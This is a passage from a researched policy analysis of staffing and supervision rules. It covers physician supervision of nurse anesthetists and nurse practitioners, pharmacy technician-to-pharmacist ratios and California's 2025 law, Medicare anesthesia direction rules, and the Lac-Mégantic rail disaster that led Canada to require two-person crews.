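Iowa opted out in December 2001, and ten more states followed by the end of 2003. AANA's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt Outs* (2026) lists 27 states and Guam as of July 2026. Vermont and Ohio were the latest, according to Becker's ASC's *The 27 states where CRNAs don’t need physician supervision* (2026). AANA's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care* (2026) reports that the mayor of Washington, D.C. also removed barriers to nurse anesthetists' practice in September, apparently by opting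 out. Medical societies had urged her not to in a letter published by AAOMS, the oral surgeons' association, arguing that the city had no shortage like those in rural states.

The total includes partial exemptions, such as Utah's and Wyoming's, which cover only certain small or rural hospitals. Colorado's governor exempted only rural hospitals in 2010, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his authority to do so, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2015). More than a decade later, another governor extended the exemption to the rest of the state. A governor can also reverse the decision alone. Montana opted out in January 2004, and a new governor ended the exemption in May 2005, then restored it after hearing more about the reasons for it.

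An opt-out lifts only the federal requirement. State law may still require a physician's involvement, and a hospital can always require it. The anesthesiologists' society, ASA (2026), maintains that nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight" of nurse anesthetists. AANA counted Ohio as the 45th state to update its law on nurse anesthetists' relationship with physicians, according to Becker's ASC's *Ohio updates CRNA laws* (2026). Both claims can be true because Ohio replaced "supervision" with "collaboration", which ASA can count as oversight.

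This dispute over definitions dates back to at least 2001, when the anesthesiologists told CMS that only New Hampshire allowed unsupervised practice. The nurse anesthetists gave figures from 20 to 39 states, depending on which laws and which words they counted. Independent researchers had found 18 states.

### Deaths with and without an anesthesiologist

The study that anesthesiologists cite most often, *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (Silber, Kennedy and colleagues, 2000), appeared while the federal rule was under review. It used Medicare claims for older patients who had general or orthopedic surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. An anesthesiologist had performed or directed the anesthetic for about 194,000 of them but not for the other 23,000. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients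 within 30 days when no anesthesiologist was involved, and 6.9 more per 1,000 among patients with complications.

HCFA's reviewers objected that both groups included nurses working under physicians, so the study did not compare supervision with its absence. They also objected that the data came from bills rather than medical records and that the researchers counted deaths from any cause. AANA adds in its critique that in most of the undirected cases nobody had determined who gave the anesthetic.

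The size of the difference is also hard to explain. According to a 1999 Institute of Medicine report, anesthesia caused about one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anesthetics, and the reported excess is 500 to 750 times that rate. Older surgical patients are at more risk than average, but hardly by that much, so most of the extra deaths cannot have been anesthetic accidents in the usual sense. Anesthesiologists may have prevented deaths from other causes, for example by noticing before surgery that a patient had a weak heart, or they may have worked at better hospitals.

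HCFA's own estimate was too low for a different reason. HCFA applied the 8 percent increase in the odds of death only to deaths caused by anesthesia, which gave about three or four extra deaths per 10 million anesthetics. This assumes that an anesthesiologist cannot prevent any other kind of death, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

### How patient selection distorts the results

Differences in patients and hospitals can bias safety comparisons in either direction. If hospitals give the sickest patients to anesthesiologists, nurses working alone will appear safer than they are. An anesthesiologist writing for AORN, the association of operating room nurses, said this happened every day. But anesthesiologists tend to work in large hospitals with intensive care units and more specialists, which makes them appear safer than they are.

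A small imbalance in patient risk could produce the whole difference in death rates in the Pennsylvania study. Suppose that high-risk patients have a 10 percent chance of dying within 30 days and everyone else has a 1 percent chance, whoever gives the anesthetic. A group in which 23 percent of patients are high-risk will then have 2.7 more deaths per 1,000 patients than a group in which 20 percent are, slightly more than the difference in the study. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded diagnoses, but billing data may not show how frail a patient looked to the person who assigned the case.

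In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) examined about 481,000 Medicare hospital stays from 1999 to 2005. They compared deaths and complications before and after 14 states opted out of the federal supervision requirement, and made the same comparison for states that did not opt out. They found no evidence that opting out increased deaths or complications, and recommended ending the requirement in every state. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the study.

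Comparing a state before and after its opt-out removes many lasting differences between hospitals, but hospitals can still change which patients they give to nurses working alone. A more serious weakness is that an opt-out allows unsupervised practice without requiring it, so most patients may receive the same care as before. If the opt-out changed the arrangements for 5 percent of patients and raised their risk of death by 8 percent, the state's overall death rate would rise by only 0.4 percent, which is far too little to detect in half a million hospital stays. The results are good evidence against a large rise in deaths in the opt-out states, but they do not show that supervision has no value.

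*Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, a systematic review, describes a study of 1.14 million obstetric operations at 369 American hospitals. Of these hospitals, 23 percent used only nurse anesthetists and 39 percent used only anesthesiologists. Outcomes were not consistently worse at the hospitals that used only nurse anesthetists, but the two groups may have treated different kinds of patients, because women with dangerous pregnancies often go to larger hospitals.

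In 2014 reviewers for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found no randomized trials comparing physician and non-physician anesthesia. The observational studies covered more than 1.5 million patients, but the reviewers could not say definitively which kind of care was better. A later British review, *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, described the American findings as contradictory and the true effect as almost impossible to find, because it is difficult to adjust for patient factors.

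Even a perfect trial would need about six million anesthetics in each group to detect a doubling of anesthetic deaths from four to eight per million. The long-term decline in deaths does not isolate the effect of anesthesiologists either. Anesthesia became 40 to 60 times safer between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, and some physicians credited the growing number of anesthesiologists. But the number of nurse anesthetists had also doubled between 1970 and 1985, and monitoring equipment had improved greatly.

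### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

In 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, proposed letting several kinds of nurses practice independently. *Battle Lines Drawn* reported at the time that nurse anesthetists were the most disputed group. The department's final rule gave independence to nurse practitioners but left out nurse anesthetists.

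Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied 44 of the department's emergency rooms after this change. The sickest patients usually see a physician, so comparing physicians' patients with nurse practitioners' patients would mislead. Chan and Chen instead used the number of nurse practitioners on duty when a patient arrived. Having more on duty raises the patient's chance of seeing one, for reasons that have little to do with how sick the patient is.

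They estimated that seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician lengthened the visit by 11 percent on average, raised the cost of emergency care by 7 percent and increased preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days by 20 percent. But productivity overlapped considerably between the professions, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time.

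The method can still give wrong results if shifts with more nurse practitioners differ in other ways, such as by being busier or having fewer staff overall. The results also apply mostly to patients whom either profession might have treated, and much less to those who would always see a physician. Most importantly, the study compares nurse practitioners with physicians. Nurse practitioners still treat patients in states that require supervision, and the study cannot show how much a supervising physician would have improved the nurse practitioners' decisions.

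### Access, fees and professional interests

Nurse anesthetists argue that supervision rules restrict care in places where anesthesiologists are scarce. They are often the main providers of anesthesia in rural hospitals, and without them some of these hospitals could not offer surgery or obstetrics. Most states that opted out gave access as their main reason, according to *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy*. But that study did not find that opting out increased access to inpatient surgery, and its results for outpatient surgery were inconsistent. A rural surgeon could already serve as the supervisor without an opt-out, which may help explain these results.

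Anesthesiologists emphasize their medical training, which prepares them to diagnose and treat unexpected reactions. Several who had once been nurse anesthetists told HCFA that they had not understood the difference until they went to medical school. Nurse anesthetists reply that they have specialized in this work for years and must pass a national examination. All new graduates now also need a doctorate, according to Becker's ASC's *The biggest CRNA changes in 2025*.

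Both professions also have money at stake. When an anesthesiologist directs a nurse anesthetist, Medicare pays each of them half the fee, and a nurse working without direction can collect all of it. Medicare therefore saves little by dropping the physician. An anesthesiologist may direct up to four anesthetics at once and collect four half-fees, about twice the payment for doing one case personally. AANA, whose members would collect the other half of the fee if the requirements ended, complains in a letter to the head of CMS that the requirements exist because anesthesiologists seeking higher pay asked for them.

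The hospital or surgery center that employs the staff has the clearest reason to want fewer physicians. If an anesthesiologist costs $500,000 a year and directs four operating rooms with 1,000 cases each, the physician adds $125 to the cost of each case. At the federal value of $14.2 million per life, preventing one death in about 114,000 cases would justify that expense. Anesthesia causes at most one death in 200,000 cases, so preventing all of those deaths and no others would not be enough, though preventing brain damage and other injuries would add some value. If physicians prevent 2.5 deaths per 1,000 cases, as the Pennsylvania figures suggest, the value of the lives saved is hundreds of times what the physicians cost. The case for paying an anesthesiologist therefore depends mainly on whether they prevent deaths from causes other than anesthesia, which researchers have not settled.

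Insurers can change these incentives without a change in the law. In October 2025 UnitedHealthcare cut its payments to independent nurse anesthetists by 15 percent, except in eight states. The insurer will keep some of the savings from unsupervised practice, so hospitals will have less reason to adopt it.

The nurse anesthetists have kept asking CMS to drop the federal rule. Washington Examiner's *Nurse anesthesiologists lobby Oz to cut ‘red tape’ in industry* quotes their president complaining of "two people coming in to do the same job". An executive order President Trump signed in October 2019 called for ending unnecessary supervision requirements. CMS proposed a large deregulation package on November 5, 2026, but the hospital changes listed in National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* (2026) did not include anesthetist supervision. CMS did ask for comments on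 letting nurse practitioners and physician assistants make nursing-home visits that now require a physician, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026).

### The pandemic waivers

In March 2020 CMS suspended its rule requiring physicians to supervise nurse anesthetists for the duration of the Covid-19 emergency, wherever state law allowed. Several governors also suspended requirements that nurse practitioners have agreements with physicians. The federal waiver ended in May 2023, and supervision again became a condition of payment in states that had not opted out.

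Arizona's governor opted out of the federal supervision requirement for nurse anesthetists in March 2020 and Oklahoma's did so in August, and these exemptions did not expire with the pandemic emergency. Massachusetts and New York, which had both suspended their requirements for nurse practitioners, later passed laws that let them practice without a physician's agreement after two years of supervised practice in Massachusetts or 3,600 hours of practice in New York. Limiting the mandate to new practitioners is sensible, since they probably gain the most from supervision.

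*NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026), a blog post by CM&F Group, which insures nurse practitioners, claims that the pandemic waivers proved nurse practitioners could practice safely without physician oversight. The waivers did show that clinics could operate that way, but the period is a poor test of safety because patients postponed routine care, hospitals moved staff around, and Covid itself changed death rates.

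### Paying a physician to sign

A nurse practitioner who wants to open a clinic in a state without full practice authority must first find a physician willing to sign an agreement. The physician may work elsewhere and charge a monthly fee. Suppose the fee is $1,000, the clinic has 400 visits a month, and the physician spends five minutes reviewing each of 20 charts. The physician then earns $1,000 for 100 minutes of work and reviews one chart in twenty, after the patient has left.

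The incentives favor light review. The nurse practitioner chooses the physician, much as a shipowner chooses a flag, and can look for another physician if reviews become slow or critical. The physician earns more per hour by reading less. Reliable figures on fees and on how often physicians review charts are scarce, partly because the agreements are private contracts. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *TIP snapshot* summarizes research that found uneven use and enforcement of these agreements.

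Some agreements provide real supervision, especially when the physician works in the same building and discusses difficult cases every day. Even a distant physician may be useful if they answer the phone. But a law that requires only a signed agreement also allows the physician to provide no supervision at all.

Paid signatures also complicate the evidence on repeal. If a state abolishes agreements that physicians had barely honored, patients will probably do no worse, because they lose very little supervision. Researchers who compare outcomes before and after the repeal would then be right to conclude that it did no harm, but they would learn almost nothing about the effects of attentive supervision.

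## Supervision ratios in pharmacies and operating rooms, 1980s to 2026

The physician who signs a nurse practitioner's agreement may work miles away and review one chart in twenty. Pharmacists usually work a few steps from the technicians they supervise and check every prescription the technicians fill, so their supervision is much harder to fake. But an employer can still weaken it by adding technicians, which leaves the pharmacist with the same legal responsibility but less time for each check.

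### How the ratio sets the time for each check

In the five drugstores described in *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, one technician entered the prescription and printed a label. Another took the drug from the shelf, counted the pills and labeled the bottle, and the pharmacist made the final check. Pharmacists interviewed for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* said this check involves opening the bottle, rereading the label, matching the drug's code number and comparing the pills with a reference picture.

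Take a pharmacist who does nothing but check, and technicians who each fill 20 prescriptions an hour. With one technician, the pharmacist has three minutes for each check. With two it is 90 seconds, with three it is a minute, and with four it is 45 seconds. More generally, if there are *n* technicians who each fill *r* prescriptions an hour, and the pharmacist spends a share *d* of the hour on other duties, the number of seconds for each check is

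3,600 × (1 − *d*) / (*n* × *r*)

A pharmacist with four technicians who spends a third of the hour on phone calls, vaccinations and patients' questions has 30 seconds.

A supervision ratio limits only *n*. If a counting machine doubles the number of prescriptions each technician fills, the pharmacist has half as much time for each check, although the ratio stays the same. A new technician who takes over phone calls and disputes with insurers fills no prescriptions and gives the pharmacist more time for checking, but counts the same toward the ratio as one who fills bottles. Like the 80,000-pound rule for flight engineers, the ratio is easy to enforce but measures workload badly.

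Pharmacies save a lot on labor when each pharmacist supervises more technicians. If a pharmacist costs $65 an hour, a technician costs $22, and each technician fills 20 prescriptions an hour (illustrative figures), the labor for each prescription costs $4.35 with one technician per pharmacist and $1.91 with four, a saving of $2.44. If the pharmacy makes a mistake, the patient bears the harm, and the pharmacy may pay only if the patient claims compensation.

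This risk might matter little to the pharmacy. According to *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, a study of community pharmacies found 278 dispensing errors in 109,558 prescriptions, about 0.25 percent, and the average paid claim for dispensing the wrong drug or dose was nearly $125,000. One such claim would cancel the saving from the looser ratio on about 51,000 prescriptions. If the looser ratio doubled the error rate, that many prescriptions would include about 128 extra errors, but the pharmacy would still save money unless at least one of them led to a paid claim.

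### State limits on technicians

Many American states cap the number of technicians a pharmacist may supervise. A Washington State statute set the limit at one, with separate ratios for pharmacies in hospitals and similar institutions. By 2019 the state's rule allowed three in any setting. That September its pharmacy commission dropped the limit and let each pharmacy's manager decide, provided the pharmacists on duty can supervise the technicians "satisfactorily", according to Quarles' *Washington Eliminates Technician to Pharmacist Ratio*.

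Most other changes also loosened the rules. Broughel and Yatsyshina (2021), in *Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements*, counted 18 states with no cap on technicians per pharmacist in 2016 and 22 in 2020. Nine more states relaxed their caps in those years. Only Tennessee tightened its cap, and it did not lower the maximum it allowed in special cases.

| State | Technicians per pharmacist, 2016 | Technicians per pharmacist, 2020 |
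|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 2 | 4 |
| Colorado | 3 | 6, if most are certified |
| Indiana | 4 | 6 |
| Idaho | 6 | No cap |
| Washington | 3 | No cap |
| Tennessee | 3, or 4 if one is certified | 2, or up to 4 in some cases |

The trend toward looser limits has continued. In a letter to California legislators, *Joint Sunset Review Oversight Hearing* (2025), the chain drugstores' trade group, NACDS, counted 24 states with no cap on technicians per pharmacist. In March 2025 an Oklahoma legislative committee approved a bill to allow four technicians per pharmacist, up from two. A 2026 Minnesota bill would remove that state's limit of three.

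Broughel and Yatsyshina, who favor looser rules, wrote that risks to patients did not seem to have increased where states relaxed or dropped their caps. NACDS went further, telling the legislators that no evidence suggested ratios improved safety. Neither gave error rates from before and after a change, so their claims amount to saying that nobody has noticed any harm. Harm can go unnoticed because a drugstore error usually affects one person, who may never learn of it, and doesn't bring investigators to the scene as a derailment does.

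Whether a looser ratio causes more dispensing errors would be fairly easy to test, unlike the safety of one-person trains. If it raised the error rate from 0.25 to 0.30 percent, a study using the usual statistical standards could detect the difference with about 170,000 prescriptions under each ratio, or a few times more if errors cluster in particular stores. NACDS's members fill over three billion prescriptions a year. A state could let some stores use the higher ratio and have someone recheck a sample of finished bottles. This would give a useful answer within months, but legislators have instead argued for years about which side should have to prove its case.

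### California's 2025 law

California had one of the strictest caps on pharmacy technicians. A pharmacist working alone could have one technician, and each additional pharmacist could have two. Pharmacy chains lobbied for years to change this. A bill in the 2017–2018 legislative session would have raised the cap to four, and another bill failed in 2024 after the state's pharmacy board opposed it.

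In March 2024 the California State Board of Pharmacy surveyed pharmacists about the cap. It analyzed 4,517 responses, some of which appear in its *Licensing Committee Report* (2024). Outside hospitals and similar institutions, 84 percent of pharmacists in management considered the limit of one technician inappropriate. When asked for a better number, 38 percent of these managers chose two, 27 percent chose three and 9 percent chose four. Another 22 percent would have left the number to the pharmacist-in-charge, who is responsible to the state for the pharmacy's compliance with the law. Managers may be more aware of labor costs than the people they manage, and the committee asked to see the responses from non-managers.

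The change finally passed in a bill that also extended the board's legal existence, which was due to expire. Some version of such a bill has to pass, so legislators can use it to enact a change that has failed on its own. The Assembly approved a cap of four, and the Senate reduced it to three. A health care workers' union argued that supervising four technicians would be "orders of magnitude" more work, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). It would be at most four times as much work, but that is still a lot if the pharmacist is already rushed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 1, 2025. The same day, he signed another bill that raised the number of physician assistants one physician may supervise from four to eight, according to Awanyai's *AB 1501 Becomes Law* (2025).

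Three technicians is only the maximum. The pharmacist-in-charge decides how many to use, and nobody may interfere with that judgment. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026), the pharmacist-in-charge must also make sure that the pharmacy has enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction. In principle this rule is better than a fixed number, because it takes account of the workload. But the pharmacist-in-charge typically works for the company that pays the wages, and may find it hard to insist on a more expensive schedule. The Senate also removed a requirement that pharmacies keep staffing schedules for the board to inspect. Those schedules would have helped inspectors find out whether anyone had overruled the pharmacist.

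### When technicians check technicians

Several states and hospitals have tried taking the final check away from the pharmacist. Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, describe how this worked in a Wisconsin pilot:

1. The pharmacist confirms that staff have entered the prescription correctly, and reviews whether the drug suits the patient.
2. A technician fills the bottle.
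3. A second technician, whom the state's rules recognize as qualified for the task, verifies that the bottle contains the right product.
4. The pharmacist counsels the patient.

The pharmacist remains responsible for clinical decisions but no longer has to look at the pills. A pharmacy that adopts this arrangement can therefore add technicians without giving the pharmacist more products to check.

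Researchers have studied tech-check-tech, in which one pharmacy technician checks another's work, much more in hospitals than in community pharmacies, and they have reported benefits in hospitals. Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication*, compared how accurately technicians and pharmacists checked cassettes of individually packaged doses at two hospitals in the Los Angeles area. *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement* made a similar comparison at a pharmacy that served both walk-in and mail-order customers. This pilot limited which prescriptions technicians could check and set training requirements, so its results apply to trained staff checking selected prescriptions.

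High accuracy scores in such studies can mislead, because most doses are correct before anyone checks them. If 100 of 10,000 doses are wrong, a checker who catches 95 of the errors lets five through, and 99.95 percent of the doses that leave the pharmacy are right. A checker who catches only half of the errors sends ten times as many wrong doses to patients but still scores 99.5 percent. Someone who approved every dose without looking would score 99 percent.

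Planting errors gives a clearer measure of how well checking works. Pharmacy Times (2003) reported that independent double checks caught 93 to 97 percent of errors planted in simulated orders and medication carts. It also explained that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own, because they tend to see what they expect to see. This supports having a second person check, but that person doesn't have to be a pharmacist. The task is to match a product to a label, and a technician who does it all day without interruptions might well be better at it than a pharmacist who often stops to answer the phone.

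None of this tests clinical judgment. A bottle can match its label and still contain a drug that reacts badly with the patient's other medicines. Under the Wisconsin arrangement, the pharmacist must check for such interactions when reviewing the prescription. Under the older arrangement, the pharmacist also saw the prescription again at the end and had a second chance to notice a strange dose. A study that counts mismatched pills does not measure how often pharmacists caught a problem on that second look.

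### Remote review and central filling

A pharmacy can also use central filling, in which one large pharmacy prepares prescriptions for many others. California's rules allowed this for refills if the two pharmacies had the same owner or a contract. Both were responsible for filling the order properly, but the local pharmacy still had to review the patient's drugs and offer advice. The written instructions to the patient had to name the pharmacy to contact with questions. These conditions address the risk that each pharmacy might assume the other has done the check, which a supervision ratio does not address.

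In remote processing, a pharmacist works on prescriptions from outside the pharmacy. California allowed this under a waiver during the Covid-19 emergency, and in 2025 NACDS asked the legislature to allow it permanently so that staff in the store could concentrate on work that had to be done there. The 2025 law removed limits on practicing outside a licensed pharmacy, and the board voted to write rules for remote processing. During the emergency, California also temporarily allowed three technicians per pharmacist, a limit it later made permanent. At least six other states raised or suspended their caps, or authorized increases, in response to the pandemic. Indiana, for example, raised its cap from six technicians to eight.

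Remote work may improve the checks themselves. A pharmacist at home has no line of customers to watch, and a chain can send prescriptions from a busy store to a pharmacist who has time. But a remote pharmacist who verifies the product must rely on an image and cannot tip the pills into a tray. Ratios also become harder to apply. If five pharmacists review prescriptions from thirty stores, somebody has to decide which of them supervises a given technician, or whether the state should count prescriptions instead of people. (Regulators face a similar choice when one remote operator watches several vehicles.)

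### Workload and minimum staffing

The evidence that overwork causes pharmacy errors comes mostly from pharmacists' own accounts. In a survey of Nebraska pharmacists, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, one in three had been involved in an error in the previous six months. They blamed most of the problems on workloads that made them rush. Most errors caused no permanent harm. One respondent recalled no recent error that had reached a patient, and attributed this to a workload that was "now manageable". The eight pharmacists in the focus groups on verification also complained of heavy workloads, interruptions and pills of similar size.

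Technicians less often see the ratio itself as a risk. In a survey that Pharmacy Times described in *Pharmacy Technician Regulation*, 18 percent of technicians said they had encountered an error that they linked to having too many technicians per pharmacist, but 36 percent didn't know whether their state had a ratio requirement.

These reports are believable, and the arithmetic is a reason to expect them, but they cannot show how many errors an extra minute would prevent. People who have made a mistake may prefer to blame the workload, and busy stores would have more errors than quiet ones even if they checked each prescription equally well.

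Pharmacists at some American chain stores walked out over working conditions in 2023. A cap on technicians would not have addressed their complaint, because it does not limit how many prescriptions a store accepts, and it can prevent the store from giving an overworked pharmacist more help. California has also tried setting a minimum staffing level. Legislators expanded the state's "No Pharmacist Left Alone" requirements after the pharmacy board surveyed pharmacists about prescription volumes, vaccinations and errors. The survey identified serious concerns about workloads in chain stores, according to Hinshaw's *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements*.

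It can make sense both to require a minimum number of helpers, so that the pharmacist doesn't have to do everything alone, and to cap the number of technicians, so that the pharmacist has time to supervise them. But neither rule requires a busy store to hire a second pharmacist.

### What happens to the pharmacist's time

The chains' best argument is that counting pills wastes a pharmacist's training. If technicians take over routine work, pharmacists can advise patients, review their medicines and manage chronic diseases. Those tasks may prevent more harm than checking each bottle more slowly.

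Some evidence from hospitals suggests that delegation can improve work as well as make it cheaper. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards*, a systematic review, describes a study in which technicians prepared records of patients' medicines at discharge under a pharmacist's supervision. The proportion of records completed rose from 63 to 79 percent, and the pharmacists worked more efficiently. In another study, technicians made errors in 3.8 percent of the discharge prescriptions they transcribed, compared with 18.7 percent for physicians.

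But a looser ratio does not guarantee that pharmacists gain time. Under California's new cap, the owner of a store with two pharmacists and two technicians could replace one pharmacist with a third technician. The store would still have four workers, and its labor costs would fall from $174 to $131 an hour at the illustrative wages above, but it would have half as many pharmacist hours for checking prescriptions and advising patients. If the owner instead kept both pharmacists and added a technician, patients might get more advice, but the store would save nothing on wages.

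California legislators considered requiring chain pharmacies to schedule enough pharmacists, with overlapping shifts, whenever they offered patient care beyond dispensing and immunizations. The Senate deleted the requirement from the 2025 bill. A pharmacist can still decline to provide a service if too few pharmacists are on duty to do it properly, which protects the patient from a hurried consultation but leaves them without the service.

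### Four operating rooms

Medicare's rules on anesthesia describe the supervisor's work in more detail. To be paid for directing up to four anesthetics at once, a physician must perform seven tasks for each patient. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, requires the physician to examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthesia plan and take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them up where applicable. The physician must also make sure a qualified person performs the rest, check on the patient frequently, stay available for emergencies and provide any care needed afterward.

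If the physician takes on a fifth case or omits one of the tasks, Medicare classifies the work as "medical supervision" instead of "medical direction". *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, describes supervision as a lower level of involvement. The limit is a condition of payment and does not bar the hospital from operating.

Medicare's list of what a supervising physician must do is harder to satisfy without real supervision than a pharmacy ratio is, because a physician who never enters the room breaks the rule even with only two patients. At a California State Board of Pharmacy committee meeting in June 2025, a speaker who thought technology left room for a looser pharmacy ratio also wanted a clearer definition of supervision. Such a definition could look like Medicare's list.

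Even so, the tasks can overlap. Suppose each operation needs the physician in the room for 20 percent of the time, at moments unrelated to events in the other rooms. With two rooms, both will need the physician at once 4 percent of the time. With four rooms, at least two will need the physician at once 18 percent of the time, which is more than four times as often and adds up to nearly an hour and a half in an eight-hour day.

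A hospital can reduce overlapping demands on the supervising anesthesiologist by staggering operations so that patients don't all go to sleep at 7:30 in the morning. But staggering wastes expensive operating-room time, so the pressure to save money that led hospitals to adopt the four-room arrangement also discourages them from making it safer. Staggering also doesn't prevent emergencies from occurring in two rooms at once.

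## Accidents that brought crew rules back, 2009 to 2017

A crash that kills dozens, unlike a pharmacy mistake, can make a government restore a staffing requirement within weeks, sometimes before anyone knows whether staffing contributed. Four transport accidents between 2009 and 2015, two in New York State, one in Quebec and one in the French Alps, led to new requirements for crews. How long each requirement lasted depended little on whether it would have prevented the accident.

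### How one-person trains came to Quebec

The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), a small company with about 170 employees and 510 miles of track, did not need the regulator's permission to run trains with one-person crews. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains how this happened.

Only one other federally regulated railway in Canada, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador, had run one-person trains. It started in 1996 without seeking an exemption from the operating rules and had a collision on the second day. Investigators found that the one-person crew had contributed to the collision. The railway resumed one-person trains in 1997 under 69 conditions it had worked out with employees and the regulator, Transport Canada. The conditions were supposed to make one person as safe as two, and included 120 to 130 hours of training, closer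 supervision, and devices that warn of nearby trains and track vehicles.

In 1998 Transport Canada rejected an industry proposal for general rules on one-person trains because the rules would not ensure an equivalent level of safety. In 2008 it approved a revision of the operating rules with a short clause in General Rule M that let a lone crew member carry out instructions written for two. Unions had objected, according to *Lac-Mégantic* (Campbell, 2015), a critique from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. Railways no longer needed an exemption to run one-person trains, so they no longer had to accept conditions like the 69 attached to an earlier exemption.

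MMA had considered those conditions unattainable. In a risk assessment it sent to Transport Canada in 2009, after the rule change, it argued that a person working alone is more attentive. Officials were worried about the company's record on fatigue, maintenance and rule compliance. But in February 2012 they told MMA that Transport Canada did not issue approvals for one-person operations, and that the company only had to follow the existing rules. The remaining obstacle was the union contract, which the company and the union renegotiated that April.

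MMA extended one-person operation to the line between Farnham and Lac-Mégantic in July 2012. It had planned about four hours of training, but several engineers received only a short briefing in a manager's office, in some cases less than an hour before their first trip alone. Transport Canada started work on a guideline for judging such plans in 2009 and published it in March 2013.

### The runaway train

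On the night of July 5, 2013, an MMA engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes, none of them on the tank cars. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. The lead locomotive was smoking, but he left it running to keep up the air pressure and went to a hotel.

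The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine. Air leaked from the brakes, and at about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the center of town, where its oil ignited and killed 47 people.

A conductor might have made a difference at two points. On a two-person crew, the conductor decided how many hand brakes to set. The investigators found that two-person crews consistently set at least the company's minimum number, while some engineers working alone did not. Another lone engineer had just parked a train a few miles away with five hand brakes instead of the required eleven. But tests showed that one person could set enough brakes in a reasonable time. They also showed that the minimum of nine for the oil train would not have held it either, which only a proper brake test would have revealed.

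A conductor might also have objected to leaving a smoking locomotive running. The engineer asked a traffic controller for a second opinion, and the controller agreed to leave the locomotive until morning. Only the taxi driver who took the engineer to the hotel questioned the decision.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada listed 18 causes and contributing factors, and crew size was not among them. The board said it "could not be concluded" whether having one person on board had contributed. Campbell argued that the evidence pointed to crew size as a cause and that the board had "demoted" it to a lesser finding. He asked whether political pressure was the reason, but did not show that anyone had intervened.

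The board's caution was justified, but it is easy to misread as a finding that a conductor would have made no difference. If, for example, a conductor had a one-in-five chance of correcting the brake test and an independent one-in-five chance of getting the locomotive problem dealt with, the chance of preventing the disaster would have been 36 percent. Investigators still could not have said that a conductor would have prevented it.

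The US Federal Railroad Administration later argued that a two-person crew's failure to set enough hand brakes does not show that the second person is unnecessary, because poor training or rules may be to blame. That is reasonable, but it makes the value of a second crew member hard to test, because no accident can count against the larger crew if officials blame crew size when one person makes a mistake and training when two people do.

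A conductor would also have gone to the hotel, so nobody would have been watching the train when the fire started. The siding beside the train had a derail, which stops a runaway by forcing it off the rails. MMA left the train on the main track, which had no derail, partly because it stored cars on the siding.

### Canada's two-person order

Transport Canada issued an emergency directive on July 23, hours before a House of Commons committee was due to discuss rail safety (The Canadian Press, 2013). In the directive, Transport Canada (2013) acknowledged that the cause of the accident "remains unknown at this time". Railways had to put at least two qualified people on any train with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods, except in yards and terminals, and could not leave those trains unattended on a main track. They also had to lock unattended locomotives. The ban on unattended trains addressed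 what had gone wrong at Nantes much more directly than the crew requirement did.

The directive expired at the end of 2013. Permanent operating rules replaced it for most railways, and Transport Canada issued a new directive on January 1 for companies outside the industry association, according to The Canadian Press (2014). The crew requirement became part of General Rule M. The text published by Transport Canada set a minimum crew of two for freight trains with one or more loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The same rule kept the clause that allowed one-person trains, so railways could still run them with other freight. Canadian railways draft their operating rules and the minister approves them, so together they could change the crew requirement without a vote in Parliament.

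The order cost the industry very little, because only two railways had used one-person crews and MMA gave them up. At the illustrative $400 a trip used earlier, a conductor on MMA's two oil trains a week would have cost about $42,000 a year. MMA kept everything it saved on wages, but its insurance, $25 million according to Campbell, covered only a twentieth of the $500 million that the trustee handling its bankruptcy hoped to raise for the victims and other claimants.

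The investigators did not recommend a second crew member. In January 2014 they asked for stronger tank cars, better route planning and emergency plans for oil shipments. In August they called for more physical defenses against runaways and more thorough safety audits, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TSB report outlines ‘multitude of factors’ behind Lac-Megantic train derailment* (2014). Maine is ten miles from the town and was served by the same railway. A state review there found existing practices adequate and did not address one-person crews. The state's transportation commissioner told the Sun Journal he was not prepared to advocate a crew mandate.

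Too few one-person oil trains ran for anyone to measure how the Canadian rule affected safety. A second person could not prevent every oil accident. A Canadian National train derailed in New Brunswick in January 2014, although the company did not run one-person trains.

### Casselton

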